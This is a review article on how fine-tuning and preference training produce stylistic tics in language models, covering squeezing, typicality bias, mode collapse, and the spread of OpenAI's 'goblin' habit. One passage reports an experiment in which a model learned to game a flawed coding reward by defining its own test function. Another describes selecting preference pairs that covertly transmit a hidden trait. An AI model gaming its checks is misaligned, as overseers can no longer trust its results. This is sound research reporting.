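The rejected token's probability fell by about 4 percentage points, yet A's rose by 11. B and C also became less likely, although neither was the rejected token in any pair. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect and show that it is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely. Rejected tokens are often unlikely when another model or a person wrote the rejected responses.

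To look for the effect in real training, Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on small Pythia and Qwen models with 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probability of many kinds of response. The chosen responses, the rejected ones and rephrasings of both all became less likely, while the log-probability of the text formed by the model's most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data. They suggest that concentrating probability in this way could make a model repeat phrases, though they did not count repetitions.

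Squeezing could therefore make a device more common even if raters never favoured it. If an SFT model's most likely paragraph ending already begins "It's not just a hobby, it's", pushing down the probability of unlikely endings would make that beginning even more likely. The same push would make the device rarer if a plain ending were the most likely. Because squeezing amplifies a habit that is already dominant, it would matter most in later rounds of training, or after SFT on text from older chatbots.

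### A preference for familiar text

Raters may also favour a response because it sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, which takes its name from a prompting method for recovering variety, call this typicality bias. They write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the response's real usefulness, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that is the same for every response to the prompt. The base model's probability serves as the measure of familiarity, on the grounds that pre-training has taught it which text is common. Substituting this reward into the optimum produces a factor of $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$, which is just $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$. The noise cancels, leaving

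$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Whenever $\alpha$ is positive, $\gamma$ exceeds 1 and the distribution becomes sharper. If three equally useful answers start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a $\gamma$ of 2 changes these to 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%.

To measure $\alpha$, the team took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A difference of one standard deviation in familiarity multiplied the odds that people would find a response more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47. On four other preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred response the higher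 probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs.

The bias looks real, but these estimates don't show how much it sharpens a long response. With an $\alpha$ of 0.57 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the formula gives a $\gamma$ of 6.7, which would be extreme. However, *Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for a response of $T$ tokens is $1 + \alpha/(\beta T)$. At 200 tokens that is only 1.03, and the probabilities of the three answers would barely change. The effect could still be substantial for very short answers.

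*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfect estimate of the raters' reward would preserve the bias, because the bias is in people's preferences.

Sharpening can make a stylistic device more or less common. Suppose that one stock ending with a corrective negation has a probability of 20% and a single plain ending has the other 80%. A $\gamma$ of 2 would cut the device's share to 6%. If the 80% is instead divided among 80 plain endings at 1% each, the same $\gamma$ would raise the device's share to 83%, because each plain ending is less likely than the stock one. Sharpening could therefore favour phrases whose wording hardly changes. Most corrective negations need a new X and Y each time, though, which spreads their probability too.

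Typicality bias, a preference for text the base model finds likely, does not explain the overused words well. The base model in Juzek and Ward's experiment almost never wrote "nuanced", so this bias would not favour such a word. Something else must have made such words common first, perhaps the examples used for SFT.

### How far training narrows the output

Even without a bias towards familiar text, the KL-regularised objective can favour narrow output. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the target distribution. With weak regularisation, or with equal rewards for all correct answers, that target tends to concentrate on a few responses. Both tendencies follow from the optimum derived above. Equal rewards leave the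 ratio between two responses' probabilities unchanged, so if the reference model wrote one of two equally good answers 100 times as often as the other, the ideal trained model does too. When the rewards differ slightly, a small $\beta$ turns the difference into a large gap in probability.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every response that had one under the reference model, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But a plain sentence with a probability of 0.1% meets this condition, and a reader would hardly ever see it.

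Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how narrow base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 are on reasoning questions, news, stories and writing under constraints. Their measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of the average entropy per token and can be read as the number of plausible next tokens. It is 1 when the next token is certain, 10 when ten tokens are equally likely, and 2.8 when three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a later version of the work, reports that the branching factor fell with alignment and that the probability became concentrated early in the response. Once the first few words set the format and tone, the model has fewer ways to continue.

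The aligned models had gone through both SFT and preference tuning, so this comparison can't attribute the fall to either. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, examined the stages separately in OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. They asked the models for random choices, such as a digit or a die roll, in 100 different wordings. The base models' most likely answers varied with the wording. After SFT, nearly all the wordings produced the same distribution of answers, which was close to one the base model had already produced for at least one wording. DPO and reinforcement learning then concentrated the probability further on the main answers in that distribution. The combined probability of those answers ended at 1.43 times its base-model level for OLMo 2 and 1.28 times for Tülu 3.

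So in these tasks preference tuning mostly strengthened choices that SFT had already made. This isn't universal, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that SFT can make output more or less diverse depending on the model and the data. A narrow range of output also doesn't imply a high rate of corrective negation, because the output could just as easily narrow to plain sentences. Narrowing explains why a habit would become uniform, but the choice of habit would have to come from the reward, the examples or the squeezing effect.

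### A shift shared by every position

At each position in a text, a language model computes a vector called the final hidden state, which its output layer converts into scores for the next token. In October 2026, Li and colleagues found that preference training added nearly the same vector to the final hidden state at all positions, for different prompts and for both chosen and rejected responses. Such a uniform change could make certain words more likely throughout a text.

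A ranking loss depends on the difference between two responses, so a shift that affects both about equally hardly changes it. In four runs, the shift lowered the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by at most 2.7. The loss did little to stop the shift from growing, and eventually the shift could push one token's score above all the others.

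The main experiment trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four responses about driving. The trained model put the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists, but when it wrote text, 96% of its samples degenerated, mostly into repeating the meaningless token "textt". The same per-token ranking loss caused collapse in 14 of 17 base-model lineages. Two of them, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B, cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash" instead of repeating one token.

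Li and colleagues also showed that the shift caused the collapse. Adding it to an untouched base model reproduced the repetition, but adding random vectors of the same length did not. When they subtracted half of the shift's effect on the collapsed Llama-2 model's scores, the share of degenerate samples on 60 prompts fell from 100% to zero. The repeated tokens had usually been very unlikely in the base model, so this process differs from squeezing, which favours tokens that are already likely.

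Textbook DPO did not collapse because a pair nearly stops contributing to its loss at a much smaller lead per token than under the per-token loss. Textbook DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole response, so it reaches the margin of 5 at an average lead of only about 0.3 per token. The per-token loss averages them, so a pair keeps contributing until the lead is about 42 per token. For SimPO, a variant of DPO that also averages over tokens and has no reference model, the figure is about 2.4. The table shows runs of Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback pairs. A public reward model compared each trained model's answers with those of the model it started from.

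| Loss | Lead per token | Degenerate samples, usual training | Degenerate samples, three times as long | Wins over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 42 | 99% | 99% | 26%, then 17% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 2.4 | 0.7% | 80% | 10%, then 7% |
| Textbook DPO | 0.3 | 3% | 1% | 68%, then 66% |

The per-token loss collapsed even with a reference model, so having one was not enough to prevent collapse. Standard DPO still produced the shared shift, but the shift was smaller and didn't single out any token. SFT alone produced a similar shift. In another run, SimPO started from a model that had already been through SFT and did not collapse. The reward model scored its answers above the starting model's 63% of the time after the usual amount of training but only 34% of the time after three times as much, so stopping early helped even without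 a visible breakdown.

*ECHO* studies collapse onto single tokens and families of words. The shared shift may also raise the rate of rhetorical devices, but this is untested. A corrective negation takes several tokens in the right order, so a constant push towards "not" would more likely produce stray negatives than well-formed contrasts. A smaller shift might still lead the model to write a corrective negation where it was already close to doing so. Researchers could check this in an ordinary DPO model by subtracting the shift and counting corrective negations before and after.

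## How a rewarded device spreads to other contexts and later models

In the fourth step of the hypothesis, a device spreads beyond the prompts on which training rewarded it. The best-documented example from a commercial lab is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces how ChatGPT came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

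After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the rise alarming at the time. It gave no absolute rates, so both words may still have been rare.

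GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise in March 2026, and this time OpenAI checked which users were seeing the goblins. Many had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, which added a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) telling the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

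A request for playfulness explains some of that, but the rise from one model to the next suggested a cause in training. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the advantage, or whether people or a language model supplied the judgments behind the reward. The audit is good evidence that training rewarded answers with creature words. It is weaker evidence that training rewarded the words themselves, because those answers may also have been more playful in general, which is what the reward was for.

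The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training in samples without the prompt. Training that added the same amount to a word's log-odds in every context would produce this pattern. For example, if the rate under the Nerdy prompt rose from 1% of responses to 10%, a rate of 0.01% elsewhere would rise to about 0.1%. The word would still be rare without the prompt, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would hear from some who noticed it.

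The increase was less uniform across personalities in the finished models. According to OpenAI's chart in PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared with 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default. They fell under Efficient and Professional. These figures show that the habit spread furthest to personalities that resemble Nerdy. They don't necessarily contradict the training curves, because they come from different models and different users' requests.

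Tests can easily miss a habit that depends this much on context. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong post written before OpenAI's explanation, tested five GPT models with short questions, such as a request for a creature beginning with G. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.5 didn't write "goblin" in any of its 30 answers to three such questions. The post's author took the results as evidence that the habit didn't come from RLHF, but OpenAI's explanation later contradicted that conclusion.

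### Why some habits stay in one context

Establishing that the Nerdy reward caused the rise elsewhere would require training the same model again without that reward. OpenAI published no such experiment, so something else in the training run could have raised both rates.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on small open models, using SFT instead of reinforcement learning. They told Qwen3-4B to include the word "goblin" in every answer to a set of ordinary requests, and kept the answers that did. They then fine-tuned separate copies of a model on these answers, each with a different system prompt. The table shows how often the trained models mentioned goblins.

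| System prompt during training | Rate under that prompt | Average rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| A persona (average of three) | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| None at first, then a persona (average of three) | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The habit spread widely when a model was trained under a generic prompt, but stayed almost entirely within the persona when it was trained under one. The exception was a model that had already learned to mention goblins with no system prompt. Its average rate under the other prompts was 46.4% after that first stage, and persona training raised it further, even though that training never used those prompts.

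Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context. Training under a prompt that evokes a similar persona changes this default, while training under a prompt that evokes a distant one mostly changes how the model responds to that persona. They measured how far each of 15 system prompts moved the model's internal activations from their default state. The farther a prompt moved them, the more the behaviour learned under it tended to be confined to that prompt. The correlation, averaged over four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

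One of their personas was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. After a model was trained with that line, its goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher with the line than without it. This suggests that rewarding goblin mentions only under the Nerdy prompt should have produced the habit only there, unless the model already tended to mention goblins by default. The earlier rise with GPT-5.1 makes such a tendency plausible.

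Reinforcement learning may also spread habits more readily than SFT. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a flawed coding reward, and it learned to cheat by defining its own test function. The model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt, which described an expert programmer, and in 41.8% to 54.7% under three other prompts, one of which included an instruction not to exploit the reward. But an expert programmer may be closer to a model's default than a nerdy mentor is, so the wider spread could be due to either the training method or the prompt.

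*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a case closer to style. Early in a reinforcement learning run, code divided into several helper functions tended to earn higher rewards. The model then began to write elaborate helper functions even when doing so broke a rule about the main function's name. The paper infers the cause from the order of events, without a controlled comparison.

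### The feedback loop through reused outputs

A device can also spread from one model to the next. Developers often train a new model partly on text that an older one wrote. If a reward has made a device more common in the older model's answers, the new model learns the higher rate during SFT, and its preference tuning starts from that rate. OpenAI describes this loop as part of the goblins' history.

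A simple calculation shows how the loop can make a device more common. Suppose people use the device in 1% of their responses, SFT exactly reproduces the rate in its examples, and preference tuning multiplies the odds of the device by 2.61, as in the earlier example of a 52.4% preference. In the table, the first model learns only from human examples, and developers remove the reward before the fourth model.

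| Share of later models' SFT examples written by the previous model | First model | Second model | Third model | Fourth model, no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Half | 2.6% | 4.5% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| All | 2.6% | 6.5% | 15.3% | 15.3% |

If none of the training examples come from the previous model, the device's rate returns to the human level as soon as the reward is gone. If half do, the excess over the human rate halves with each new model, and if all do, it never shrinks. This calculation may understate the problem, because developers often keep only the highest-scoring answers for SFT, and a reward that favours the device will make it more common among those.

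Preference data that includes an earlier model's responses makes a later model use the device more often only if the chosen responses contain more of it than the rejected ones. This can happen when a model with the habit wrote the chosen responses but not the rejected ones.

The habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins persisted in GPT-5.5 despite OpenAI's first attempt to remove it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and these mentions dropped in GPT-5.4's traffic, although the model hadn't changed. The company also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had outside Nerdy, even though ChatGPT never offered that personality with GPT-5.5.

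A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing the two words. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were relevant. This is consistent with the loop, but OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of these examples from the effect of any training with the reward before it was removed. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

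Corrective negation would be much harder to trace than "goblin." That word is rare enough in ordinary answers that a text search finds nearly every misuse, and deleting the examples that contain it removes little useful data. A filter for "rather than" would remove many good sentences. More complex patterns are difficult even to count, as the false hits of Boggia's detector showed.

### Whether copying alone makes a habit grow

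In the calculation above, copying preserves a habit but only the reward makes it grow. Experimental results are mostly consistent with this. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy and a mystical, effusive tone, then repeatedly trained them on their own outputs without rewarding the trait in each round. The traits rarely rose by 15 or more points on a 100-point scale, the threshold for counting as amplified. *The Alignment Game* (2025) studies loops that do include such a reward, and develops a theory of how preferences compound when selected outputs return to the training data.

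Selecting outputs with several different rewards can stop the narrowing. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proves that this keeps a variety of outputs in circulation, but in its simulations diversity declined quickly when one objective dominated. A device that all the rewards favoured could presumably still spread.

Deleting every example of a habit may not fully remove it. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs never mention it. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to favour owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the outputs made of digits and punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. They repeated this to produce three chains of ten generations each.

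The first models mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% after one step and 21.1% by the tenth generation. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. These rates may not be typical, because the researchers had picked two of the three starting models for having more output that passed the filter. When the researchers removed the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, although their activations still showed the change.

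It is uncertain how far this applies to commercial training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. According to Vo and colleagues, the effect disappeared in that study's setting when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters. In the original experiments, the effect also required the two models to share a base model or behave very similarly, so lists of numbers are unlikely to spread it from one company's model to another's.

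Preference pairs may be a more likely route. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way to select pairs that carry a hidden trait. A teacher model scores the responses in each pair with and without a system prompt describing the trait, and researchers keep the pairs where the prompt most increases the teacher's preference for the chosen response. The selected pairs look unrelated to the trait, but training a model on them with DPO produces the trait, even if that model is different from the teacher. This shows that preference data can carry a hidden trait, but ordinary datasets don't go through this selection, so it doesn't show that they usually do.

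### Similar models from different labs

Reused text can carry a device from one company's models to another's. The largely model-written SFT data for Tülu 3, for example, was used to train versions of Meta's Llama. In Zhao and colleagues' goblin experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote all the training answers, and Llama-3.1-8B learned from them as readily as Qwen did. After training under the generic prompt, Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. However, every training answer contained the word, so the experiment provides little evidence about devices that appear in a small share of examples.

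Text can also pass between labs by accident. The web pages used for pre-training increasingly contain model-written text, and the next models' training data will include recent research papers, which often use "rather than".

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared more than 70 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, collecting 50 answers per request from each model. They measured similarity using embeddings, which represent texts as vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between two different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical vectors.

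Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines or contamination with model-written text as possible causes, but note that the question remains open because companies keep their training secret. Advertising written by people also uses many stock phrases, so two models can share a phrase without one having learned it from the other.

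Jiang and colleagues gave 0.1 to 0.2, the typical similarity of answers to unrelated requests, as a guide to the scale, but their similarity scores need a better baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with about 61% of same-request pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data. Some excess similarity remains, but much of the similarity Jiang and colleagues measured comes from answering the same question.

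Nobody has measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of the ones they received. The models' most common metaphor, that time is a river, appeared in 90.2% of the responses the team re-examined from the original study, but it is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time.

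Embeddings are also a poor measure of style. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to different requests, two answers from the same model had a similarity of 0.111, and two from different models had 0.109. Either each model's style is hardly distinctive or, more likely, the embeddings mostly fail to capture it. Direct counts of devices, such as those by Peng, Reinhart and their colleagues, are more informative. They show that different labs' models overuse some of the same constructions, but at different rates, and that the words they overuse also differ.

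Models could come to share a device without training on each other's text if their developers relied on the same judges. For example, anyone can tune a model on UltraFeedback, which records GPT-4's preferences. If a judge favours corrective negation, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in Peng and colleagues' tests, every model trained on its choices is pushed towards using it. A widely used reward model with the same preference would have the same effect.

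Shared judges may matter most where people's tastes differ. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings or preferences, from 25 people per item. LLM judges and reward models matched the human ratings less well when answers were similar in overall quality but divided the raters. A single judge would apply the same taste to such answers each time, even though people in a group would prefer different ones.

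A model that learns from another model's answers should pick up its particular words, as Llama picked up Qwen's mentions of goblins, while models trained on the same judge's preferences should converge on whatever that judge rewards, even though they start with different vocabularies. Researchers could separate the two effects by training some copies of one base model on answers from different labs' chatbots and other copies on different judges' preferences, then counting the devices in each copy's output.

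## Which training stage adds the devices, and what else could explain them

Some developers publish a checkpoint after each training stage, so researchers can give every checkpoint the same prompts and see when a device becomes more common. Two studies have done this for corrective negation. Both included the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, but their findings conflict on how preference tuning affected it.

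### Rates after each stage

Peng and colleagues gave their 1,061 Chinese prompts to 12 open checkpoints from five model families. Every family had a base model and an SFT model, and Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 also had a DPO model. The table shows how uses of the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* per 10,000 characters changed between stages.

| Family | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | +0.015 | no DPO checkpoint |
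| Tülu 3 (built on Llama 3.1) | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |
| MiMo | +0.131 | no DPO checkpoint |
| InternLM2 | +0.165 | no DPO checkpoint |

All seven changes are increases, so both stages seem to add the device. The evidence for SFT is weak, though. The changes in DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3 are close to zero, OLMo 2's increase becomes a decrease without the truncated answers, and much of MiMo's rate comes from concentrated repetition. Only InternLM2's increase has no such known problem.

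The increases at DPO are larger than those at SFT in the same families, about eight times as large in Tülu 3, but they are still small. If answers averaged 1,000 characters, an increase of 0.154 would mean about 16 extra uses across all 1,061 answers. The two families also share much of their preference data, so they aren't independent tests.

Zamaraeva and colleagues ran a similar comparison in English. They had three Tülu 3 checkpoints write research papers from 100 of the titles and abstracts they had given the GPT models. The third checkpoint, the final model, had also gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The table gives the rate of "rather than" per 1,000 words in the first drafts.

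| Writer | From 2019 sources | From 2026 sources | Uses in all 100 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 0.04 | 0.44 | 23 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 0.09 | 0.22 | 21 |
| Tülu 3, final model | 0.04 | 0.21 | 26 |
| Original authors | 0.07 | 1.11 | 451 |

The two columns of rates exclude nine sources for which the SFT model refused to write the paper or produced only a stub. The phrase was rare at every stage, and its rate in the final model was no higher than after SFT. But with so few uses, the comparison can detect only large effects. If the uses were independent, these counts would be hard to reconcile with a doubling between SFT and DPO, but not with a rise of about a quarter.

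Zamaraeva and colleagues cite the writer Eryk Salvaggio, who attributes "it's not X, it's Y" to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. That stage, shown in the final row for Tülu 3, made little difference to the model's use of "rather than". But Tülu 3's run was short, and commercial developers may use this kind of training far more heavily.

### What the conflict leaves undecided

The two studies tested the same stages of the same model but differed in almost everything else. One counted a Mandarin construction in answers to ordinary requests, and the other counted an English phrase in research paper drafts that averaged about 1,300 to 1,650 words.

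The difference in prompts may matter most. Tülu 3's preference pairs are built from general requests to an assistant, so DPO could have made corrections more common in answers to such requests but not in research papers. In that case, the third step of the hypothesis would hold for this model and the fourth would fail.

The DPO model's rate per character would also rise if it answered more of the Chinese prompts in Chinese and fewer in English, even with no change in its Chinese prose.

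Tülu 3's preference data don't predict the results either. In the idealised calculation with a β of 0.1, the length-adjusted odds ratio of 1.09 for "rather than" would multiply the phrase's odds by about 2.4, and the Mandarin construction's adjusted odds ratio of 0.95 would cut its odds by about 40%. In fact, the Mandarin construction became more common and "rather than" didn't. The Mandarin odds ratio is uncertain enough to be compatible with a rise, but the results don't support the idea that a device's advantage in the preference pairs determines how often the model later uses it.

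The checkpoints are public, so anyone could resolve much of this conflict by counting both constructions in English and Chinese, in ordinary answers and in papers.

### Open models mostly lack the habit

A larger problem is that most of the open checkpoints don't overuse the device. In Peng and colleagues' main comparison, ten of the twelve used the Mandarin construction fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.942 in the human texts. The highest rate among the twelve was 1.41, well below the commercial models' lowest rate of 2.38.

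Preference tuning by itself therefore doesn't produce a high rate of the devices. Something more specific to the commercial models must be involved. It could be their larger size, their additional rounds of training, or the private preference data their developers use.

They are also newer. GPT-4o, from 2024, used "rather than" about as rarely as human writers did in 2019, and Tülu 3 is built on a Llama model from the same year as GPT-4o. Zamaraeva and colleagues point out that they couldn't run an early Claude model, so their comparison can't separate the effect of a model's age from the effect of who made it.

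Tülu 3 may use the phrase sparingly partly because GPT-4o does. GPT-4o wrote part of Tülu 3's SFT data and judged its preference pairs, and a model trained largely on a chatbot's text and choices has little opportunity to acquire a habit the chatbot lacks. If that is right, Tülu 3 is better evidence about GPT-4o than about how GPT-6-sol came to use the phrase 18 times as often as people did.

### Em dashes and the markdown theory

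Em dashes are easier to count than corrective negations, because a program can search for a single character. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models from five companies to write 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, then repeated the request with an instruction to write in flowing prose and avoid markdown, the plain-text code that chatbots use for headings, bold text and lists. The table gives the number of em dashes per 1,000 words for eight of the models.

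| Model | Em dashes, no instruction | Em dashes, told to avoid markdown | Markdown features, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 | 6.15 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | 5.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.91 |

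Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, but individual essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. Every model in the table is within or below that range, and only some are well above the average.

Freeburg theorizes that language models' em dashes come from markdown. Technical documentation and forum posts, which make up much of the text used for pre-training, use hyphens and lines of dashes to separate items and sections. A model could learn from these texts that a dash marks a boundary. When a user asks for plain prose, the headings and bullet points disappear, but the em dash can stay because it is also ordinary punctuation. Later training then increases or decreases how often the model uses it.

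Some of the results are consistent with a link between markdown and em dashes. Across the twelve models, those that used more markdown by default also tended to use more em dashes, with a correlation of about 0.57. Claude Opus 4.6 almost stopped using em dashes when told to avoid markdown, even though the instruction didn't mention them. This suggests the two habits are related, but the instruction also asked for flowing prose, which could explain the drop.

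The persistence of em dashes in GPT-4.1 is weaker evidence, because a model that had learned them from novels would likely also keep using them when told to avoid bullet points. In a further test that explicitly banned em dashes, GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 used 1.57. This shows that the tendency is strong in those two models, but not where it came from.

The theory is also hard to disprove, as Freeburg acknowledges, because it can explain a high rate as markdown that later training amplified and a low rate as markdown that later training suppressed.

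### A device that training removed

Freeburg also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model used em dashes 0.49 times per 1,000 words, and the tuned model used none. Markdown features fell from 28 to 5.

The rate of 0.49 comes from only four em dashes in 8,186 words. If the two versions had the same underlying rate, all four would appear in the base model's text about 5% of the time. Including the tuned model's unrestricted essays from the main experiment, which had no em dashes in roughly 10,000 words, lowers that chance to below 1%. However, all four could have come from a single essay, so the evidence that the rate fell after tuning is moderate.

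The direction of the change matters more than its size, because em dashes became rarer in Llama 3.1 Instruct, whereas Juzek and Ward's comparison of a similar pair of Llama models found hundreds of words that became more common after pre-training. Preference tuning can raise or lower a device's rate. If the responses that raters choose contain a device less often than the ones they reject, the device's reward is negative and the optimum reduces its rate. But Llama 3.1 Instruct also went through SFT, so comparing it with the base model can't show which stage made em dashes rarer. Freeburg uses "RLHF" to mean all the training after pre-training.

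According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the podcast host Theo Von that his team had added more em dashes to its models' writing because users liked them, and that there were now too many. This is the clearest statement from a developer that a model uses a device because people preferred it. Altman didn't explain how the team added them, so the team could have used preference pairs, SFT examples or something else.

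### Old books and sales copy in the training data

Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, proposes that the em dashes could also come from printed books that AI companies scanned for training data. GPT-3.5 hardly used em dashes, and GPT-4o used about ten times as many, by Goedecke's estimate. Companies started scanning books between those two models. Court filings show that Anthropic began in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar. If the scanned books were older than the pirated e-books that companies had used before, they would contain more em dashes, because the dash was most popular around 1860.

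Old books use too few dashes to explain GPT-4.1's rate on their own. Dashes reached about 3.5 per 1,000 words in 1860, compared with about 2.5 to 2.75 in recent decades. A model that learned only from books of 1860 and matched their dash rate perfectly would use about 3.5, a third of GPT-4.1's rate. Even *Moby-Dick*, which Goedecke cites for its 1,728 em dashes, has only about 8 per 1,000 words. Some later stage must have amplified whatever the books contributed. Goedecke is also puzzled that models would pick up the punctuation of old books but so little else of their style.

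To test the markdown theory, Freeburg proposes pre-training a model on text with little markdown, such as books or transcripts of speech, and expects it to use few em dashes. If the books were from the nineteenth century, Goedecke's old-books theory would predict many. Nobody has yet trained such a model.

Boggia suggests that corrective negation may similarly come from the many advertising and motivational posts on the web that use it, but describes this explanation as plausible but unmeasured. Researchers could measure it by counting how often the construction appears in each genre of an open pre-training corpus.

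The best evidence that models learn sentence patterns in pre-training comes from *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs across many texts. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share a template, though the only word they have in common is "a".

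Shaib and colleagues checked whether the templates that OLMo-7B Instruct used were among the 50,000 most common six-word sequences of parts of speech in a sample of its pre-training data. They found that 75% of the templates were, compared with 34% of other sequences. The model learned the templates early, since at the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, it already predicted text that matched a template much more easily than other text.

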